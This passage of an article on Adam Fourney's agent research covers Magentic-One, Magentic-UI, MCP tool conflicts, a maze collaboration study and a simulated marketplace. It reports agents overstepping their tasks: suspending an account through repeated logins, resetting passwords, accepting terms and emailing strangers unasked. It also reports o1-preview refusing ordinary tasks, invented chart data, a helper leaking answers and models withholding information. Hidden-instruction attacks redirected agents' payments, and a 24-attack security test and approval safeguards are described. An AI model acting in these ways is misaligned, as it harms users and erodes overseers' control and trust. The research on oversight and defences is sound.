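| Magentic-One with GPT-4o | 32.3% | 25.3% | 32.8% |
| Magentic-One with GPT-4o and o1-preview | 38.0% | 27.7% | no score |
| Best other system, October 2024 | 40.5% | 26.4% | 57.1% |
| People | 92.0% | no score | 78.2% |

The AssistantBench figures include partial credit. The second version has no WebArena score because o1-preview refused many of the tasks, including a request to create a group with certain members.

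On GAIA, the difference between 38.0% and 40.5% is well within the margin of error, so Fourney and colleagues called their system statistically comparable to the leader. By the same standard, it was not clearly better than systems that scored 33%. More distinctively, the same team of agents did fairly well on all three benchmarks, while most competitors had been tested on only one. The scores are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since released far stronger models than GPT-4o and o1-preview.

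The researchers also removed parts of the GPT-4o version and ran it on GAIA's 165 public questions. Replacing the Orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose the next agent cut performance by 31%. Removing an agent cut it by 21% to 39%, and removing FileSurfer caused the largest drop. The remaining agents sometimes found a workaround. FileSurfer read a program and predicted its output when Coder and ComputerTerminal were unavailable, and the team looked online for a PDF viewer when it didn't have FileSurfer.

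To find out why tasks failed, the researchers had GPT-4o read the logs, write a report on each failure and group the causes. The most common cause was repeating an action that had already failed, such as an unsuccessful web search. The second was accepting an answer without checking it, and the third was getting lost in menus and pages. Using GPT-4o let the researchers cover far more logs than people could have read. However, GPT-4o also powered most of the agents, so it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes as an agent.

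### One model or a team

A strong enough model might not need a team. Fourney and colleagues argue that an LLM can choose more easily among four agents than among dozens of actions. This advantage should shrink as models get better at choosing tools, while the drawbacks of coordination remain. Magentic-One needed dozens of LLM calls for most tasks, and a task could take tens of minutes and cost several dollars. Its agents sometimes duplicated one another's work or failed to pass on what they had found. Unneeded agents could also distract the Orchestrator.

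In an earlier test on 120 difficult mathematics problems, Wu and colleagues found that a pair of AutoGen agents outperformed both GPT-4 alone and a version of ChatGPT that could run code. But a different method, in which several agents debate the answer, did worse than GPT-4 alone. Adding agents is therefore not enough to improve results, and much depends on how they work together.

The tests with components removed do not settle the question either. When the researchers took out FileSurfer, the team lost both an agent and its tool for reading files. The simpler Orchestrator had no ledgers or plan, but a single agent could keep those too. A fair test would give one model the same tools, records and time as the team. Fourney and colleagues believed that the multi-agent design was a main reason for their results, and noted that most of the other leading systems also used several agents, but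 they left measuring the design's advantages to future research.

They suggested that a team might be most useful on long tasks, where the extra planning is worthwhile. The AssistantBench results support this. The GPT-4o version scored higher than the best other system on the hard questions (16.9% to 13.3%) but lower on the easy ones (69.9% to 81%). The GAIA results do not show the same pattern. The o1-preview version was slightly ahead of the leader on the easiest questions and behind it on the two harder levels.

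The argument for separate agents that depends least on these scores is that they make the system easier to develop. A programmer can improve WebSurfer without changing Coder, use a cheaper model for simple work, or add an agent for a new kind of file. These benefits could remain even if a single model matched the team's accuracy.

### Unwanted actions and precautions

During development, the agents took steps that nobody had asked for. When a configuration error kept them from logging in to a test website, they tried so many times that the site suspended the account, and then they tried to reset the password. They accepted websites' terms and conditions without consulting anyone. In a handful of cases they tried to get help from strangers, for instance by emailing textbook authors. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary accounts or tools, or because a human observer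 stopped them.

In each case the agents were pursuing the assigned task, so telling them to complete it would not have prevented the behaviour. Fourney and colleagues advised developers to run agents in containers, give them only the access they need and monitor their logs. They also recommended that agents pause for human approval before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email. Web pages pose a further risk because attackers can hide instructions in them for agents to read. Fourney and many of the same colleagues turned to human supervision in their next system, Magentic-UI.

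### MarkItDown and AutoGen's successor

FileSurfer converts documents to Markdown, a plain-text format that uses simple symbols for headings, lists and tables, before reading them. MarkItDown, which Fourney lists among his current projects, is a separate tool for this conversion. Pozo Ramos explains in *Python MarkItDown* that it accepts PDFs, Office files, web pages, images and audio. An LLM can then work with the text without special software for each format, though conversion can lose information. For example, FileSurfer could not answer questions about a document's figures or layout.

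Microsoft opened MarkItDown's public repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site, in November 2024. By March 2026, 90,410 users had starred, or bookmarked, the project, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Stars indicate wide interest but don't measure how many people use the tool.

Microsoft has since replaced AutoGen with Microsoft Agent Framework, which it calls the direct successor to both AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, another of its frameworks. Microsoft put AutoGen into maintenance mode in October 2025, according to the software company Atlan. Microsoft said at the time that it would add no features but would keep fixing bugs and security problems, VentureBeat reported. Microsoft now describes the project on its *AutoGen* page as "community managed going forward" and directs new users to Agent Framework.

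## Human oversight, failures between agents and his present role

Magentic-One's agents had accepted terms and conditions and tried to email strangers without asking their user. A month after the system's release, Fourney and seven colleagues published *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan et al., 2024), a paper on what an agent and its user need to tell each other. It lists twelve challenges, drawn from the team's experience of building agents and from earlier research into conversation and teamwork. Fourney was the fifth author.

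Three of the challenges concern what the user has to tell the agent: the goal, any preferences about how to reach it, and what to do differently next time. Five concern what the user needs to learn from the agent: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what else it has changed, and whether it achieved the goal. The last four apply in both directions. The user must be able to check the agent's behaviour, the agent should behave consistently, and it needs to choose the right level of detail and the relevant parts of past conversations.

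In one example, ChatGPT was asked to chart a well-known dataset about leaves and plotted invented data. ChatGPT could browse the web, but the tool it used to run code had no internet access. A user who knew only about the browsing would not have expected the failure. In another example, an agent could not find some data on a website and began to file a freedom of information request with the government without first telling the user, who might have approved.

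Having an agent report everything does not solve the problem either. The paper describes an agent that manages social media accounts and sends updates all day, so its user misses the important one, about a post that now coincides with a sensitive event. The paper proposed research directions but tested none of them, so it did not settle how much an agent should report.

### Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) put several of these ideas into practice. It adapted Magentic-One by making the user a member of the team, so the Orchestrator can assign steps to the user. Fourney was fourth of 20 authors.

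If a request is unclear, the Orchestrator first asks the user a question about it. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in plain English, each assigned to an agent. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes, and the agents start only after the user accepts the plan. For example, if the plan for finding a Microsoft laptop charger begins with a search on Amazon, a user who knows that only Microsoft sells the official charger can change the website before the agents waste any time.

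While the agents work, their web browser appears beside their messages. The user can pause them, click in the browser (to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus, for instance), and then hand back control. The Orchestrator can also interrupt the user, but its instructions are to try the other agents first.

Some actions need the user's approval. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls without asking because scrolling never is. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, since it could open a menu or buy a plane ticket, so a separate LLM judges whether to ask. The protection therefore depends partly on how well that LLM recognises risky clicks.

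To measure the value of human help, Mozannar and colleagues used LLMs to simulate the user on 162 public questions from GAIA, the benchmark they had used for Magentic-One. The agents ran on GPT-4o throughout.

| Who helped the agents | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% |
| A stronger model (o4-mini) | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o with notes on how to solve each question | 51.9% |

With the best-informed helper, the agents asked for help in only 10% of tasks. However, the helper also commented on their plans, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agents had none. Its notes included a solution written by a person. The researchers told it not to reveal answers, but it did so in 6% of the tasks that the agents finished. The 51.9% therefore reflects help from someone who already knows how to do the task, but people often delegate tasks they have not worked out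 themselves.

The researchers also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour. Each ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Nine found the system easy to use, but only five wanted to use it often, and eight complained that it was slow. Many edited the plans to add their own preferences. Half thought it unnecessary to approve putting an item in a shopping cart, while others were happy to approve more actions than they had to.

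One participant noticed that the agents were taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but trusted the answer anyway. Magentic-UI had given this person everything needed to catch the error, so better displays alone will not guarantee oversight. The study did not measure whether people got more done with the system, and the authors called for longer trials with a comparison group.

To test security, the team staged 24 attacks, such as fake software updates and web pages with hidden instructions for agents. None succeeded against the default settings. When the researchers switched off the precautions, hidden instructions could make the agents take harmful actions, which supports keeping approvals and isolated containers. The test was limited, though, because it included only 24 attacks and the system's own developers devised them.

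Two related projects help people supervise agents in other ways. At the CHI conference in April 2025, Will Epperson, Fourney and five colleagues presented a debugging tool for developers of agent systems. Microsoft Research also announced SentinelStep, with Fourney listed last of seven authors. It lets agents watch for events such as an email or a price change over hours or days by managing how often they check and how much they keep in their working memory.

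### Tool-space interference

Fourney and his colleagues built Magentic-One's agents to work together, but users can now extend an agent with tools from many unrelated developers. They often do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to package tools as a "server" that any compatible agent can use. Microsoft Research published *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, by Fourney, Tyler Payne, Maya Murad and Amershi, on September 11, 2025. It describes how tools or agents that are reasonable by themselves can make a system less effective when they are available together. The system may take more steps, cost more, recover badly from errors or fail.

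Their example adds GitHub tools to Magentic-One. The Orchestrator then has three ways to do the same job: open the website in WebSurfer's browser, type a command in ComputerTerminal, or call the new tools. If one agent switches to a different version of the code in the browser, the terminal stays on the old version, and the next agent may edit the wrong files. Any of the three methods would have worked if the agents had used it throughout.

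To find out how common the conditions for such conflicts are, Fourney and his colleagues collected MCP servers from two public directories. They removed duplicates and servers that were empty or would not start, which left 1,470. They then built a program called MCP Interviewer, which lists a server's tools and has GPT-4.1 plan at least one test call for each.

| Feature | Typical | Most extreme |
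|---|---|---|
| Tools on one server | Four or fewer | 256 |
| Length of a tool's reply | 98 tokens | 557,766 tokens |
| Levels of nesting in a tool's inputs | 2 | 20 |

Most servers were reasonable, but the extremes matter because one bad tool can disrupt a whole system. OpenAI accepted at most 128 tools at a time and recommended fewer than 20. The longest reply alone exceeded GPT-5's limit of 400,000 tokens.

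The survey also found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool, and 32 servers had a tool called "search". An agent with two tools of the same name cannot tell them apart, and some software refuses to run at all. Error messages were often poor too. One tool for finding academic papers returned an error message telling the agent to "retry with 0 or fewer IDs", and GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of 5,983 replies not marked as errors did report one.

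The survey does not measure interference itself. That would require giving an agent the same task with the tools separately and then together. The GitHub case is a hypothetical example. Fourney and his co-authors relied on other studies for the size of the effect, including one in which a large set of tools cut some models' performance by up to 85%. They could not fully test many popular servers because those servers require a login. The counts date from the summer of 2025, and they expected newer models to handle large numbers of tools better.

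Most of their remedies are simple. MCP could add namespaces, so that two tools called "search" become, say, "github/search" and "papers/search". Namespaces could also sort tools into groups, and an agent would choose a group before choosing a tool. Server developers could publish the typical length of replies and the models they had tested. Agent developers could shorten long replies before the model reads them. In a later talk, *Tool-space Interference* (Easterbrook and Payne), Payne suggested that marketplaces could reject servers that fail minimum standards, such as a limit on the number of tools.

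### Two agents in one maze

Two agents can also misunderstand each other in conversation, which better names and shorter replies would not fix. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Davidson, Fourney and colleagues tested how well models cooperate without a set message format. Tim Davidson did the research as an intern at Microsoft Research, and Fourney was the second of six authors.

The task is a maze on a grid of six by six squares. Each agent gets a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents talk for up to 50 turns and must agree on every move. Another model, GPT-4.1, then reads the conversation and extracts the route. The score depends on how close the agents get to the exit:

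score = (a − b) / a

Here a is the length of the shortest path from start to exit, and b is the distance left when the agents stop. If the shortest path is eight steps and they stop two steps short, they score 0.75. They score below zero if they end up farther from the exit than they began.

The researchers tested 32 models in three ways. Each model solved mazes alone with a full map, alone with both half-maps, and in a conversation with a copy of itself. Half the models were nearly perfect with the full map. About a third did significantly worse with two half-maps, so they had trouble combining the information even when working alone. But nearly all the models did worse in pairs, and the drop was especially large for small models trained to imitate larger ones.

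In one conversation, two copies of Grok 3 wrote positions as pairs of numbers, but one put the row first and the other put the column first, and neither specified the order. The start (1,1) and the exit (5,5) are the same in either order, so the two copies had no early sign of the mistake.

Stronger models tended to prevent this. OpenAI's o3 began by defining its coordinates, stating where it was and asking for the missing squares. When it worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second, because o3 partly copied its partner's vaguer style. Having o3 write only the opening message before a weak model took over greatly improved the result, although o3 had seen only half the map. Bringing in o3 later to rescue a conversation between weak models worked less well.

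The researchers expect the gap to be wider in realistic work, where there is more to misunderstand. It could also be narrower, because companies can agree on a format in advance, which the researchers deliberately ruled out in the experiment. A shared rule for coordinates would have prevented Grok's mistake.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of 11 models, supports the main finding. One agent with both halves of the information kept 93% to 99% of its full score. Dividing the halves between two copies of the agent caused a further loss three to ten times as large. Changing the prompt recovered a substantial part of the loss, so the models could coordinate better than they did by default.

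Shi, Hussing and colleagues reused the maze task with newer models in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026). GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% of the mazes with a full map, but almost none when the agents exchanged full messages. The researchers then had agents send only the probability that each move was correct, and used a small program to adjust for the models' over- or underconfidence. This at least doubled the success rate compared with unadjusted probabilities. The gain may be partly due to the mazes, however, because the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4 nano, a crude rule based on this pattern worked about as well as the adjustment.

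In the simulated physical tasks of *MECoBench* (2026), most models did better with a partner on tasks that one agent could do alone, but they generally had more trouble with tasks that required two. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that several widely used models withheld information from their partners even though they understood the task and had instructions to maximise the group's revenue, and that small rewards for sharing helped.

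Most of the models Davidson and colleagues tested are now well behind the best, but current models still have trouble collaborating. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) covers 18 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 82.2, and all the models scored lower when a teammate created a problem, by 20.2 to 46.6 points. These tests compare easy and difficult teammates, so they do not measure how much the original gap between working alone and in pairs has closed.

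### Magentic Marketplace

Unlike the agents in the maze, agents that buy and sell do not share a goal. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated market for studying them. Fourney is the fourth of its 24 authors. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers deal with agents for 300 businesses. A customer might want a certain Mexican dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, asks them about prices and amenities, receives proposals and pays for one.

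The researchers measured each customer's benefit, or utility:

U = V × F − P

V is the value of having the request met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it does not, and P is the price paid. If the dish costs $10 on average, V is $20. A suitable restaurant that charges $8 gives the customer a utility of $12. A restaurant that charges the same but has no outdoor seating gives −$8, because the customer has paid without getting what they requested.

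When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the leading models still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

When the number of search results rose from three to 100, total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may be capable of better results. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

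The agents also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues reported a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first, although for GPT-4.1 it was only about 4.5-fold in one of the two settings. In such a market, a business could gain more from replying faster than from improving its food or lowering its prices. A developer could try making agents wait for several proposals before paying.

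Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the customer's agent with fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two smaller models were more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

The restaurants and customers were invented, and no agent learned from earlier purchases. In a real market, a business that disappointed its customers might lose later sales, which could weaken the advantage of speed or deception.

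Later researchers have also tested whether order affects agents' choices. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of agents that book travel, counts a model's preferences only if the model passes a check for order effects. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that shopping agents strongly favour the options they see first. This differs somewhat from the bias in Magentic Marketplace, where the leading models favoured the first business to reply but showed almost no preference for the top search result.

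### Present role

Microsoft listed Fourney as a Principal Researcher in 2024 and, by September 2026, as a Senior Principal Researcher on the Human-AI eXperiences (HAX) team in Microsoft Research's AI Frontiers lab. His staff page still listed AutoGen as a current project almost a year after Microsoft stopped adding features to it, so parts of the page may be out of date.

Microsoft Research's tool-space post of September 2025 lists Amershi as Partner Research Manager at AI Frontiers. Horvitz was still at Microsoft Research in November 2025, when he and Fourney published the maze study. Bansal, first author of the October 2025 marketplace paper, was then at Microsoft. Mozannar, the former intern from the Copilot studies, co-authored that paper and also listed Microsoft as his affiliation.
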